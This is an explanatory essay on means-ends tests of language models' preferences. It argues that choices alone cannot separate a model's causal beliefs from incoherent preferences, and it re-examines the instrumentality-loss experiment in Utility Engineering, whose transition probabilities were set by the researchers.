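# Separating causal beliefs from preference incoherence in means-ends tests of language models

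## What a means-ends test compares

A means-ends test compares a language model's preferences over outcomes with its preferences over the actions that might bring those outcomes about. Researchers run such tests to learn whether a model's apparent goals are coherent. If a model ranks a healthier population above a sicker one but shows no preference for actions that would make people healthier, its ranking may be little more than an isolated survey answer. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) included a test of this kind in a larger study of whether language models have coherent values.

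Suppose a model reliably picks "malaria becomes rarer in this region over the next ten years" over "malaria stays as common as it is now". A researcher then describes a programme that hands out free bed nets to reduce malaria, and asks whether the model would rather see the health ministry adopt the programme or carry on as before. The model picks carrying on as before. A simple count of mismatches scores this as a failure because the model chose the end and rejected the means. The model may have made that choice because it predicts that most of the nets will go unused, because it disfavours the source of the money, or because it tends to pick whichever option comes second, and the count doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

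### Ends, means and beliefs

An *end* is an outcome the researcher measures the model's preference for, here malaria becoming rarer. A *means* is an action or policy that may bring about the end, here the net programme. Philosophers use the word broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) says that something can be a means by causing the end or by stopping whatever would have prevented it, and that it only needs some chance of working.

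To *prefer* x to y is, roughly, to consider x more desirable or choice-worthy than y, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Researchers often elicit language models' preferences by forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, showed a model two outcomes labelled A and B, told it to answer with one letter, then swapped the order and asked again. If the resulting preferences cover every pair and never form a cycle, we can assign each outcome a number, called its *utility*, so that the preferred outcome in any pair has the higher number.

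A ranking fixes only the order of these numbers, but risky choices also depend on the gaps between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has an example about a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If staying dry with free hands is worth 10, staying dry with an umbrella 5, and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it 4. If the three values are instead 8, 4 and 2, which keeps their order, taking it is worth 4 and leaving it 4.4. So a researcher who knows only how a model ranks its ends cannot, in general, work out whether the model ought to accept a means that has drawbacks.

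A *probability* here is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. A *causal belief* is a model's probability that an outcome will occur if someone takes an action, written P(outcome | do action).

P(E | do a) is the probability of the end E if someone intervenes to take action a. P(E | a) is the probability of E if we learn only that a happened, so it also reflects what we can infer from this about the circumstances.

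An act can make an outcome less likely and still be a sign of it. If ministries launch net programmes mostly where malaria is bad, news of a programme is a sign of more malaria, even though the nets prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses "efficacy" for what an act brings about and "auspiciousness" for what it is a sign of. Evidential decision theorists evaluate acts by the probability of outcomes given the act, and their formula usually agrees with the causal one when an act is not evidence about its circumstances. A means-ends test is about efficacy, but the wording of the prompt can obscure this. The template that Mazeika and colleagues used presents its options as observations about the state of the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. When an option is an action, the question reads more like one about auspiciousness.

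### The formula

Expected utility theory joins preferences and beliefs by weighting the utility of each possible outcome by its probability. The version used throughout is

U(a) = v(a) + Σₒ P(o | do a) × u(o)

U(a) is the overall value of action a to the model, and u(o) is the utility of outcome o. The sum runs over all possible outcomes. The term v(a) is the *direct value* of the action, meaning whatever the model likes or dislikes about it apart from the end under test, including costs, side effects and rules against it.

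Textbook versions usually fold the direct value, v(a), into the outcomes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam, one outcome includes both the effort of studying and the benefit of passing. Separating the two is convenient for a tester, who measures preferences over ends on their own, but it assumes that the direct value is the same whether or not the end comes about. The split is only approximate for a model whose preferences treat wasted money as much worse than well-spent money.

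Now take two actions, a and b, and a single end E that either happens or does not. The sum has two terms, and because their probabilities add up to 1 it simplifies to

U(a) = v(a) + u(not E) + P(E | do a) × [u(E) − u(not E)]

Write the same line for b and subtract it. The free-standing u(not E) cancels, which leaves

U(a) − U(b) = [P(E | do a) − P(E | do b)] × [u(E) − u(not E)] + [v(a) − v(b)]

In words:

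**preference for a over b = believed effect × value of the end + difference in direct value**

The *believed effect* is how much the model thinks an action changes the probability of the end, compared with a particular alternative. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone ought to take a job in Alaska and can either fly there, which would cost more than the job pays, or travel free on a merchant ship. Compared with staying at home, flying greatly raises the probability of getting to Alaska. Compared with taking the ship, it does not raise it at all, so the choice between them depends on price. If a tester does not name the alternative, the model has to assume one.

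Suppose the model values rarer malaria at 10 units and counts the cost of the net programme as −1. The researcher assumes that malaria becomes rarer with probability 0.60 under the programme and 0.30 without it. The preference for the programme is then 0.30 × 10 − 1 = +2, so the model should accept it. The break-even point is a believed effect of 0.10, below which a coherent model with these values turns the programme down. If the two options had equal direct value, the researcher would need only the sign of the believed effect and the fact that the model prefers malaria to be rarer to predict a coherent model's choice.

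### Why a model might reject the means

The table gives invented numbers for the same rejection under different explanations. In every row the value of the end is 10.

| | Chance with programme | Chance without | Believed effect × value | Difference in direct value | Total | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's assumptions | 0.60 | 0.30 | +3 | −1 | +2 | should accept |
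| Doubt about the effect | 0.35 | 0.30 | +0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | rejects |
| Dislike of the action | 0.60 | 0.30 | +3 | −4 | −1 | rejects |
| Preferences and beliefs that do not combine | 0.60 | 0.30 | +3 | −1 | +2 | rejects anyway |
| Response noise | 0.60 | 0.30 | +3 | −1 | +2 | accepts mostly, rejects sometimes |

Doubt that a means will achieve the end is an ordinary reason to pass it up, even when the means is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows the example of Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has asked to review a book. The professor can write the review only by accepting the request, but is very unlikely to write it even then, and so has little reason to accept.

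Dislike of the action affects the other term in the comparison. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* points out that one ought not to take a means to an end if it would be "wicked or crazy". Milder drawbacks also count against an action, and an observer can find it hard to tell whether an agent is responding to them or doubts that the action would help. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis and so expect little benefit from asking, or it may treat burdening the patient as a drawback. These two causes need different remedies, but the developer sees the same behavior in both cases.

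Only the fourth row of the table is a fault in coherence. For example, a student deciding whether to study wants to pass and can say, if asked, that studying raises his chances. But he reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and also if he is going to fail, so he should not study. He doesn't use his own belief that studying affects whether he passes. Similarly, a model might give a sensible probability when asked about bed nets and a sensible ranking when asked about malaria, but use neither when it answers the question about the programme.

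This is why two counts are kept separate. *Apparent inconsistency* is a mismatch between preferences over ends and means, counted without considering the model's own beliefs. *Residual inconsistency* is the mismatch that remains after accounting for those beliefs and the action's direct value. All the rejections in the table count as apparent inconsistency, but those that come from doubt or dislike don't count as residual inconsistency.

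Noise needs separate treatment because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Mazeika and colleagues handled this by treating each utility as a draw from a bell curve, so that the chance of picking x over y depends on the gap between their averages relative to the spread. For answers of a single token (the unit of text a model produces at each step), *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) establishes an exact match with a standard model from economics, the conditional logit. There the probability of choosing a over b is

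1 / (1 + e^−(U(a) − U(b)))

If one unit in the table equals one unit on this scale, a total of +2 means that the model accepts the programme in about 88% of samples and rejects it in the other 12%. At −0.5, it still accepts 38% of the time. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence, and a tester has to sample repeatedly. Repeated sampling doesn't remove a consistent bias towards the letter A or the first option, so researchers also swap the order. The match with the logit also doesn't guarantee that the recovered utilities reflect only the content of the options. The same paper distinguishes coherence about economic content from invariance to economically irrelevant features.

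Under the formula, a model can also pass without deserving to. For example, a model might believe that bed nets make no difference to malaria but like free public services. Its believed effect is 0 and its difference in direct value is, say, +1, so it accepts the programme. A simple test scores this as a preference for the end carrying over to the means, although the preference about malaria played no part in the choice. Repeating this one choice any number of times cannot distinguish such a case from a genuine pass. Choices over a much richer set of options can reveal more. Under a theorem by Leonard Savage, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such choices determine an agent's beliefs as well as its utilities, but only if the agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, and researchers running a means-ends test cannot assume that kind of coherence.

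### Coherent but mistaken

A model's preferences can be coherent even if its beliefs are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside whether an agent's beliefs are reasonable. It requires the agent to prefer the means that, by its own assessment, will on average lead to its ends. A standard illustration is a person who wants a gin and tonic and mixes tonic with petrol because she mistakenly believes the bottle holds gin. Her choice is coherent, even though it is terrible. Yamin and colleagues similarly point out that a decision maker can hold inaccurate probabilities in good faith.

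Suppose the model puts the effect of the net programme at 0.05. It might be mistaken, because good trials have shown an effect of 0.30, or it might only doubt something the researcher believes, because epidemiologists disagree and the researcher sides with the optimists. The test result is the same in both cases, because the formula uses 0.05 and, with a direct cost of 1, the rejection follows. Marking the rejection as inconsistent would confuse incoherence with ignorance in the first case and with disagreement in the second. Accuracy still matters to anyone who wants to rely on the model's advice, but it has to be measured separately.

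Philosophers who work with intentions instead of utilities use an even stricter criterion for incoherence. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent is instrumentally incoherent if it intends an end, believes that it will achieve the end only if it now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. A ministry can usually fight malaria in several ways, so turning down one programme would rarely be incoherent in this sense. The expected-utility form also covers means that are helpful but not necessary, but it requires numbers for the beliefs and values involved.

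### What it means for a model to believe or prefer something

Here, "belief" and "preference" refer to patterns in a model's answers and choices, and imply nothing about experience. Interpretationism, a respectable philosophical position that Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system need not be conscious or have any particular internal part that corresponds to a belief. Readers who find this too generous can follow Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, and speak of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves the arithmetic of a means-ends test unchanged.

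The evidence on whether models show such a pattern is mixed. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four small language models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software packages that differed on four graded attributes, such as safety and efficacy. A simple statistical model fitted to one set of choices correctly predicted 80.4% of another set, so the language models were weighing the attributes fairly consistently. But the attribute a model named as most important matched the one inferred from its choices only 61% of the time. A tester therefore cannot assume that a model's reports match what its choices imply.

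The patterns can also be limited to particular contexts. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) concerns a gap between how highly a model ranks an outcome and how it performs on a task when success would bring that outcome about. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly warns that language models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals. When the description of a situation changes, the model may change its belief or may take the new description as an instruction to play a role, and it is hard to tell which has happened. A probability that a model reports in one prompt is evidence about its belief in that setting, but doesn't establish that the model uses the same belief when it chooses.

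## Why choices alone cannot reveal the source of a mismatch

A model may not act on the probabilities it reports, but a tester cannot solve this problem by ignoring the reports and working out the model's beliefs from its choices. The formula for comparing two actions multiplies the believed effect by the value of the end, and the choice depends only on the product.

### Many explanations for the same choices

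In the bed-net example the programme had a believed effect of 0.30 and the end was worth 10, so the end contributed 3 units to the case for the programme. A model with a believed effect of 0.15 and an end worth 20 gets the same 3 units, and so does one with 0.60 and 5. For any positive number k,

(believed effect ÷ k) × (value of the end × k) = believed effect × value of the end

If we halve every believed effect and double the value of the end, the totals we compare between actions stay the same, so a coherent model makes the same choices. Adding more actions to the test doesn't help. If the model ranks nets above indoor spraying and spraying above a leaflet campaign, it still ranks them in the same order and by the same margins after the change. Extra samples don't help either, because in the logit model the frequency of each choice depends only on the difference in totals. The only restriction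 is that probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so here the end can't be worth less than 3.

Direct value adds more candidates, since a model that thinks nets are useless but likes free public services can reach the same total.

These models match only within this set of choices. Suppose a new trial shows an effect of 0.50, and both models believe the result. The end now contributes 5 units for the model that values it at 10 and 10 units for the model that values it at 20, so they will disagree about a programme that costs 7. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* treats this as a general feature of the theory, in which different representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. For the same reason, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, elicited language models' probabilities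 separately before using the models' decisions to estimate how they weigh different errors.

A means-ends test has an advantage here because the tester also measures preferences over the ends. Suppose the tester finds that the model values the end at 10, on the same scale as the choices between actions, and somehow knows that the programme's direct cost is 1. If the model's choices imply a total of +2, the tester can solve for the believed effect and get 0.30. But this calculation assumes that the model combines its preferences and beliefs in the way the formula requires, which is what the test was supposed to find out. Almost any choice will yield some believed effect, so an incoherent model will look like a coherent one with strange beliefs. To detect an inconsistency, the tester needs evidence about the belief from a source other than the choice under test.

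### What goes wrong when the tester assumes a probability

The easiest way to fill the gap is with a *stipulated probability*, which the experimenter either states in the prompt or assumes in the analysis. Suppose an end has a value of 10 and an action toward it has a downside of 3 on the same scale. The action is worth taking only if the model believes it raises the probability of the end by more than 0.3. The experimenter assumes an increase of 0.5, which gives a net value of 5 − 3 = +2, and so expects the model to accept. If the model instead believes the increase is 0.2, the net value is 2 − 3 = −1, and a coherent model rejects the action.

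| Model's believed effect | Total on the model's own belief | What the model does | Score if the tester assumes 0.5 | Score on the model's own belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2 | accepts | consistent | consistent |
| 0.5 | +2 | rejects | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| 0.2 | −1 | rejects | **inconsistent** | consistent |
| 0.2 | −1 | accepts | **consistent** | inconsistent |

If a model's estimate is 0.2, the test wrongly counts rejecting the action as a failure and misses the real failure, which is accepting an action that by the model's own estimate isn't worth taking. A model might accept it because it favours whichever option the prompt describes at greater length. These verdicts apply to what a model does reliably over many samples.

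A wrong assumption about the model's belief doesn't change the verdict if both values fall on the same side of the break-even point. If the model believed 0.35, its total would be +0.5, and the experimenter would be right to expect acceptance. An experimenter can also mistake a sensible acceptance for a failure, by assuming 0.1 for an action that the model puts at 0.5. Such errors are most likely for actions with large drawbacks and disputed effects, because small differences of opinion can move them across the break-even point.

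In an average over many scenarios the two errors can cancel. Let d be the share of scenarios in which the model's belief and the tester's assumption fall on opposite sides of break-even, and let r be the share of those in which the model chooses against its own belief. The simple count gets every verdict in this group backwards, so it records a failure rate of 1 − r where the true rate is r. Over the whole test,

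apparent inconsistency − residual inconsistency = d × (1 − 2r)

When r is 0 the count is too high by d, when r is 1 it is too low by d, and when r is one half it is correct. For example, if a test has 100 scenarios, belief and assumption might fall on opposite sides in 20 of them. The model follows its belief in 10 of those 20 and goes against it in the other 10. In the remaining 80 scenarios it is incoherent 12 times. The simple count and the true number of failures are both 22, yet 20 of the individual verdicts are wrong. Of the 22 flagged cases, 10 are reasonable refusals, and a researcher who reads only the flagged cases will miss 10 real failures.

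A test based on choices alone can rank a less coherent model above a more coherent one. Suppose two models both hold a causal belief of 0.2 in 20 of the 100 scenarios and 0.5 in the rest, while the tester assumes 0.5 throughout. One model always follows its beliefs and fails in those 20 scenarios. The other accepts every programme and gets a perfect score, although it acted against its own beliefs in the same 20. A new version of a model that had only become more sceptical of public policy would likewise appear less coherent than the old one.

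### Deriving beliefs from a richer set of choices

Decision theorists have long tried to recover beliefs and utilities together, using many more choices than a typical means-ends test includes. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey proposed a method that starts with an "ethically neutral" event, meaning one the agent doesn't care about in itself. If the agent is indifferent between "x if it happens, y if it doesn't" and the same gamble with the prizes swapped, it must consider the event as likely as not. Gambles on this event then put the agent's utilities on a scale. If the agent is indifferent between y for certain and an even chance of x or z, then y lies halfway between them. Once the outcomes have numbers, other gambles give the remaining probabilities. For example, an agent that is indifferent between an outcome worth 4 and a gamble worth 10 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't must put the chance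 of rain at 0.4.

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, started from preferences alone, without a special event. An *act* assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world, and the agent ranks all such acts. Savage required the ranking to be complete and free of cycles, and to respect the "sure-thing principle". Under this principle, a businessman who would buy a property whether the Republican or the Democrat won the next election should buy it without waiting for the result. Savage also required that learning about the state never reverse a preference between consequences. Someone might seem to violate this by preferring a bathing suit to a tennis racket until they learn that the picnic will be far from water. Savage answered that the consequence is something like "a refreshing swim with friends", not the suit or the racket. If preferences meet all of Savage's conditions,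 they determine a unique probability for each event and, as *Context-dependent Utilities* summarises the theorem, a utility function unique up to a linear transformation.

Separating causal beliefs from incoherent preferences by choices alone requires a very large set of choices that obey strict axioms. These choices are easy to collect from language models, since a tester can generate thousands of prompts, but causal beliefs make them hard to design. To express such a belief, a state has to specify what each action would do, for example "malaria becomes rarer if the ministry hands out nets and stays common otherwise". Savage's full set of acts then includes one whose outcome in this state is that the ministry hands out nets and malaria stays common. *A Note on States and Acts* calls such acts incoherent and discusses three ways of dealing with them, all of which limit what choice experiments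 can reveal about beliefs.

Language models may also be unable to satisfy the axioms. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that a system that picks the most likely next word must have cyclic preferences across separate prompts. For a simpler case with factual questions, suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether A is true, 0.4 when asked about B, and 0.8 when asked about "A or B". These probabilities are coherent if A and B exclude each other, but a model that always outputs the more likely word will deny A, deny B, and affirm "A or B". Goldstein's argument assumes that the model's word probabilities track the meaning of the sentences, and it allows that a model could be coherent within a single conversation. It also doesn't establish how large the violations would be, and a model that came close to satisfying the axioms might still allow a rough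 measurement. If the violations are large, though, the theorem no longer yields a probability, so the tester learns that something is wrong but not whether the model's beliefs contributed to it.

### Matching an action against a known chance

Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified the task in 1963 by adding lotteries with known chances. *"A Definition of Subjective Probability" by Anscombe and Aumann* (JonahS, 2014) summarises their distinction between a "roulette lottery", whose chances are physical and known, and a "horse lottery", whose chances are not. To measure an agent's probability for some result of a horse race, an experimenter can offer it a choice between winning a prize if that result occurs and winning the same prize with a known chance q. The agent's subjective probability is the value of q above which it prefers the roulette lottery.

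This suits a means-ends test well, because the end itself can be the prize. The tester asks the model to compare the net programme with an alternative that makes malaria rarer with a stated chance q, then varies q until the model is indifferent. At that point

v(a) + P(E | do a) × V = v(r) + q × V

where a is the programme, r is the alternative with the known chance, and V is the value of the end, that is u(E) − u(not E). If a and r have the same direct value, V drops out and q equals P(E | do a), however much the model cares about malaria. If the programme costs 1 unit more than the alternative and V is 10, the result is too low by 0.10, and a true belief of 0.60 shows up as 0.50. The tester would need a second match, for carrying on as before, to get the believed effect.

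A tester can run these comparisons on a language model in a few dozen prompts. They depend on the model accepting the stated probability q, which it may doubt, and choosing coherently between the two options. The method therefore gives a useful second estimate of the belief, but that estimate isn't independent of the coherence under test.

### When utilities depend on the state

All these derivations assume that a prize is worth the same whatever state the world turns out to be in. Economists call the difficulty that arises without this assumption the problem of state-dependent utility. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, sets it out in one line of algebra. For any state with probability p, and any other positive probability q,

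p × u = q × (p/q × u)

So we can change an agent's probabilities and rescale the utility in each state to compensate, as in the earlier halving and doubling, without changing any choice. For example, an event that seems to have a probability of 1/2 could instead have a probability of 1/3 if prizes are worth 1.5 times as much when it happens and 0.75 times as much when it doesn't. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that infinitely many probability measures fit the same preferences, and that Savage's axioms don't imply that utility is independent of the state. According to Baccelli, Ramsey's method has the same weakness because it already assumes that whether an ethically neutral event occurs makes no difference to utility.

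A side bet can mismeasure a model's belief when the value of the prize depends on the outcome being bet on. Suppose a model believes with probability 0.60 that malaria will become rarer under the programme, and the tester offers a crate of mosquito repellent if it does. The repellent is worth 1 unit to the model if malaria becomes rarer and 2 units if it stays common. The bet is therefore worth 0.60 × 1 = 0.60. A lottery ticket that pays the same crate with known chance q is worth q × (0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 2) = 1.4q. The model is indifferent between the two at q = 0.43, so the tester concludes that its probability is 0.43 instead of 0.60, which is much too pessimistic. Using the end itself, rarer malaria, as the prize avoids this error, as long as the model values rarer malaria equally however it comes about.

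Baccelli describes two kinds of extra data that economists have considered. One is verbal reports of belief, which economists who want to rely on choices alone refuse to use. The other is choices by agents who can influence which state occurs. This looks promising for a means-ends test, since a net programme is meant to influence malaria. With two states, two actions that lead to different probabilities can be enough to determine the agent's beliefs. But Baccelli's proof assumes that influencing the outcome costs nothing, or costs the same whichever way the agent does it. It also rules out utilities that depend on the state in a different way for each act. Net programmes cost more than doing nothing, and a tester usually can't rule out other differences in direct value. So a language-model test can include actions that affect the end, but the tester can't simply assume that the conditions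 for inferring beliefs from them hold.

### Asking for the belief directly

When economists have no data on the beliefs behind ordinary decisions, they usually assume them, most often by supposing that people know the true probabilities. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) argues that this practice has caused a "crisis of credibility" and that researchers should instead ask people what probabilities they assign.

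One of Manski's examples is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that proposers value fairness. Manski considers proposers with two possible aims and three possible beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. With $100 to divide, their best offers are as follows.

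| Proposer's aim | Chance rises from 50% to 100% as the offer goes from $0 to $50 | Chance rises from 0% to 100% as the offer goes from $0 to $50 | Chance rises from 0% to 100% as the offer goes from $0 to $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | $25 | $50 | $50 |
| Both players' payoffs equally | $50 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, including two that care only about their own money. An observer who sees a $50 offer can't tell what the proposer's aim was, but could rule out some types by asking how likely the proposer thought a lower offer was to be accepted.

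Manski's work on schooling gives a closer parallel to a false failure in a means-ends test. Researchers often assume that young people consider their own ability when they estimate what more schooling would earn them. If young people in fact ignore it, a researcher who is wrong about their beliefs may also be wrong about their ends, and conclude from their choices that they don't care about the returns to schooling. Manski also thinks it unsafe to assume that people's beliefs are accurate, because someone deciding whether to go to college faces the same inference problem as labour economists who study earnings, and those economists disagree with one another.

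Reported probabilities are the easiest of these tie-breakers to obtain from a language model. The tester can also ask for the belief and the choice in separate contexts, as Yamin and colleagues did, so that stating the belief doesn't affect the choice, as it can in experiments on people. But experiments on people often reward accurate reports with money, on the assumption that participants want more of it. Yamin and colleagues consider it hard to justify assuming any particular utility for a language model, or to give it a credible incentive in a simulation.

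Savage thought that preferences should be determined by decisions and "not by response to introspective questions". A similar worry applies to beliefs. Manski mostly assumes that reports describe what people believe, but a tester has to check this for language models. The belief question and the choice question also have to describe the same situation. Weber notes in *Commentary on "Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios"* that any scenario a researcher describes will be incomplete and that expectations about the missing details may affect preferences. A model might give a probability based on a well-funded net programme but make a choice based on a badly run one.

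Manski also suggests letting people report a range when they have no precise probability in mind. In the example with a break-even point of 0.3, a model that reported 0.2 to 0.4 could reasonably accept or reject. A tester who had asked for a single number might wrongly count one of those choices as a failure.

### The choice rule is unknown too

So far the argument has assumed that we know how an agent combines its beliefs and preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function, which is what it wants, and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner, because a planner can ignore the reward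 and always produce the behaviour we observed.

A model that turns down the net programme may therefore want malaria to become rarer but plan badly, want it to stay common and plan well, or want nothing and answer by a fixed rule. More observations wouldn't show which is true, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument holds even when the observer knows the agent's complete behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's choices doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and reward. By this measure, some absurd explanations are very simple, such as an agent whose only desire is to do exactly what it does. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish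 an agent that competently pursues an end from one that wants the opposite and always gets it wrong. These results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are much more complex than the absurd ones, and support this with informal arguments about how much detail an account of human biases would need.

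Deciding between explanations that fit the same choices equally well requires a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what the agent is likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann think that people rely on shared normative assumptions whenever they judge one another's motives, and they hope that a few minimal ones, with enough data, will be sufficient.

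A means-ends test needs assumptions too, even if it measures the model's beliefs perfectly. One is that a model choosing between two plainly described outcomes picks the one it prefers. This is fairly mild, because the model doesn't have to predict what an action would do. Another is that utilities don't change with the wording of each case. Yamin and colleagues impose a similar restriction, because otherwise we could explain any behaviour by giving a utility of 1 to whatever the model did in each context and 0 to everything else. The tester also has to specify the rule for combining beliefs and preferences, here expected utility with some noise. Repeated and reworded prompts can show whether a model's answers fit these assumptions. But two testers who agree on every measurement may still disagree about whether a refusal is incoherent, if one of them thinks the value of the end really changed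 between prompts.

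## Checking an existing test: the Markov-process study of instrumental values

*Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues, tests whether language models value some states of the world because they lead to others. The test depends on probabilities that the researchers appear to have supplied themselves. More capable models' preferences fit the expected means-ends pattern better, perhaps because these models connect means to ends more coherently. But the same result could appear if their beliefs are simply closer to the researchers' probabilities.

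### How the test works

The researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each in the form of a *Markov process*, which is a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Every scenario has two starting states and two terminal states. In the published example, Bob either works hard to get a promotion or does not, and these are the chances of what happens next:

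| | Bob gets the promotion and a higher salary | Bob burns out and leaves the company |
|---|---|---|
| Bob works hard to get a promotion | 70% | 30% |
| Bob does not work for a promotion | 20% | 80% |

The test starts from the model's utility for each of the four states, which the researchers estimate from forced choices. They then look for a *value function* that matches these utilities. To build one, they give each terminal state a reward and set the value of each starting state to the average reward it leads to:

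value of working hard = 0.7 × reward for promotion + 0.3 × reward for burnout

value of not working for it = 0.2 × reward for promotion + 0.8 × reward for burnout

They choose the rewards that bring the four values as close as possible to the model's four utilities. The remaining gap is the *instrumentality loss*. A loss of zero means the model values the starting states exactly as its utilities for the terminal states and the assumed probabilities imply.

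Mazeika and colleagues measure a model's scale by its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. In the conference version, they found a correlation of −55.6% between MMLU accuracy and this loss, so accuracy accounts for about 31% of the variation in loss between models (the square of the correlation).

### Where the probabilities came from

The researchers describe the transition probabilities as realistic. In their account of the experiment, they give no source for them in either the preprint or the conference version, and they don't mention asking the models for their own estimates. The numbers are probably the researchers' judgement, since nobody could look up the chance that Bob gets a promotion without knowing who he is or what the job is.

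The account is also not explicit about whether the models saw the percentages, but they probably didn't. The standard prompt contains only two options and a request to answer "A" or "B". The researchers also contrast their scenarios with unrealistic ones to argue that models reason about cause and effect, and this argument is strongest if the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. The team's released code and data could be checked to confirm this. If the models didn't see the percentages, 70% and 20% are stipulated probabilities.

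### One process by hand

If a model gives promotion a utility of 1 and burnout 0, shares the researchers' beliefs, and is indifferent to hard work itself, it should value working hard at 0.7 and not working at 0.2, and the value function fits these values perfectly.

Another model could have the same utilities for promotion and burnout but assign effort a much smaller effect. If it gives Bob a 0.5 chance of promotion when he works hard and 0.4 when he doesn't, it coherently values the starting states at 0.5 and 0.4. With rewards of 1 and 0, the value function differs from each of these values by 0.2. Fitting the rewards by least squares reduces the squared error slightly, giving rewards of about 0.92 and 0.08 and starting-state values of 0.66 and 0.24. The average gap over the four states is then 0.12, although the model's residual inconsistency is zero.

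Fitting the rewards gives the researchers little freedom. Each process has four utilities and two adjustable rewards, but a utility scale has no natural zero or unit, and the rewards do little more than set these. Each process therefore still imposes two requirements on the utilities, which makes 40 across the 20 processes. In the example, the utility of working hard has to lie 70% of the way from burnout to promotion, and the utility of not working has to lie 20% of the way. Adjusting the rewards in this example removes only a fifth of the squared error, so the fit can't compensate for a real difference in beliefs.

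The test does leave the model's ends open. A model that prefers that Bob burn out can also get a loss of zero, as long as it values hard work correspondingly less than idleness. This is a strength of the design, because the researchers don't have to assume that a model shares their preferences. However, a model that is indifferent among the four states also fits perfectly, with two equal rewards, unless the loss accounts for the spread of the utilities.

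The process for Bob's scenario also has no state for staying in the same job without burning out, which is what happens to most people who don't work for a promotion. Suppose a model assigns this outcome a value of 0.6. If Bob works hard, it puts the probabilities at 0.40 for promotion, 0.20 for burnout and 0.40 for no change, so working hard is worth 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.64. If he doesn't, it puts them at 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, which makes not working hard worth 0.53. These beliefs are arguably more sensible than the researchers' own, and the model applies them without error, yet its average gap is again 0.12.

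### What the unrealistic probabilities show

As a control, Mazeika and colleagues replaced the transition probabilities with unrealistic ones, for example by making hard work lower Bob's chance of promotion. The loss was much higher than with realistic probabilities, and it did not fall with scale (correlation +13.4%). They conclude that causal dependencies between outcomes underpin the models' utilities "in some cases".

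If the models never saw the probabilities, this control changes the researchers' assumptions but not the models' beliefs. The table shows how it would affect some invented models, all of which value promotion at 1 and burnout at 0. It gives the average gap after a least-squares fit, first with the published probabilities and then with the 70% and 20% swapped.

| Model | Utility of working hard | Utility of not working | Gap with 70% and 20% | Gap with 20% and 70% |
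|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent, shares the researchers' beliefs | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Coherent, believes 50% and 40% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Coherent, believes effort has no effect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Rates how pleasant each description sounds | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The control rules out the possibility that the fitting procedure is so flexible that any set of utilities would pass. It also shows that the models' utilities tend to differ between starting states in the realistic direction, because a model that valued the starting states equally would do equally well under both sets of probabilities. Nobody told the models that hard work helps, so this is evidence that they draw on their own knowledge of causes and effects.

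But the control mainly detects the direction of a model's beliefs. The model that believes 50% and 40% also fits better with the realistic probabilities than with the swapped ones, yet it would still have a substantial loss. So the control doesn't show that the published percentages match what any model believes, or that the remaining loss in the realistic condition comes from incoherence.

It also can't exclude the model in the last row, which has no causal beliefs about Bob. This model has a smaller loss than the coherent sceptic just because "works hard" sounds better than "does not work", as promotion sounds better than burnout. A scenario in which a pleasant-sounding activity leads to a bad outcome could help distinguish the two. The tester would then have to measure how much the model likes the activity for its own sake, because the value function gives rewards only to terminal states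 and treats any direct value of a starting state as error.

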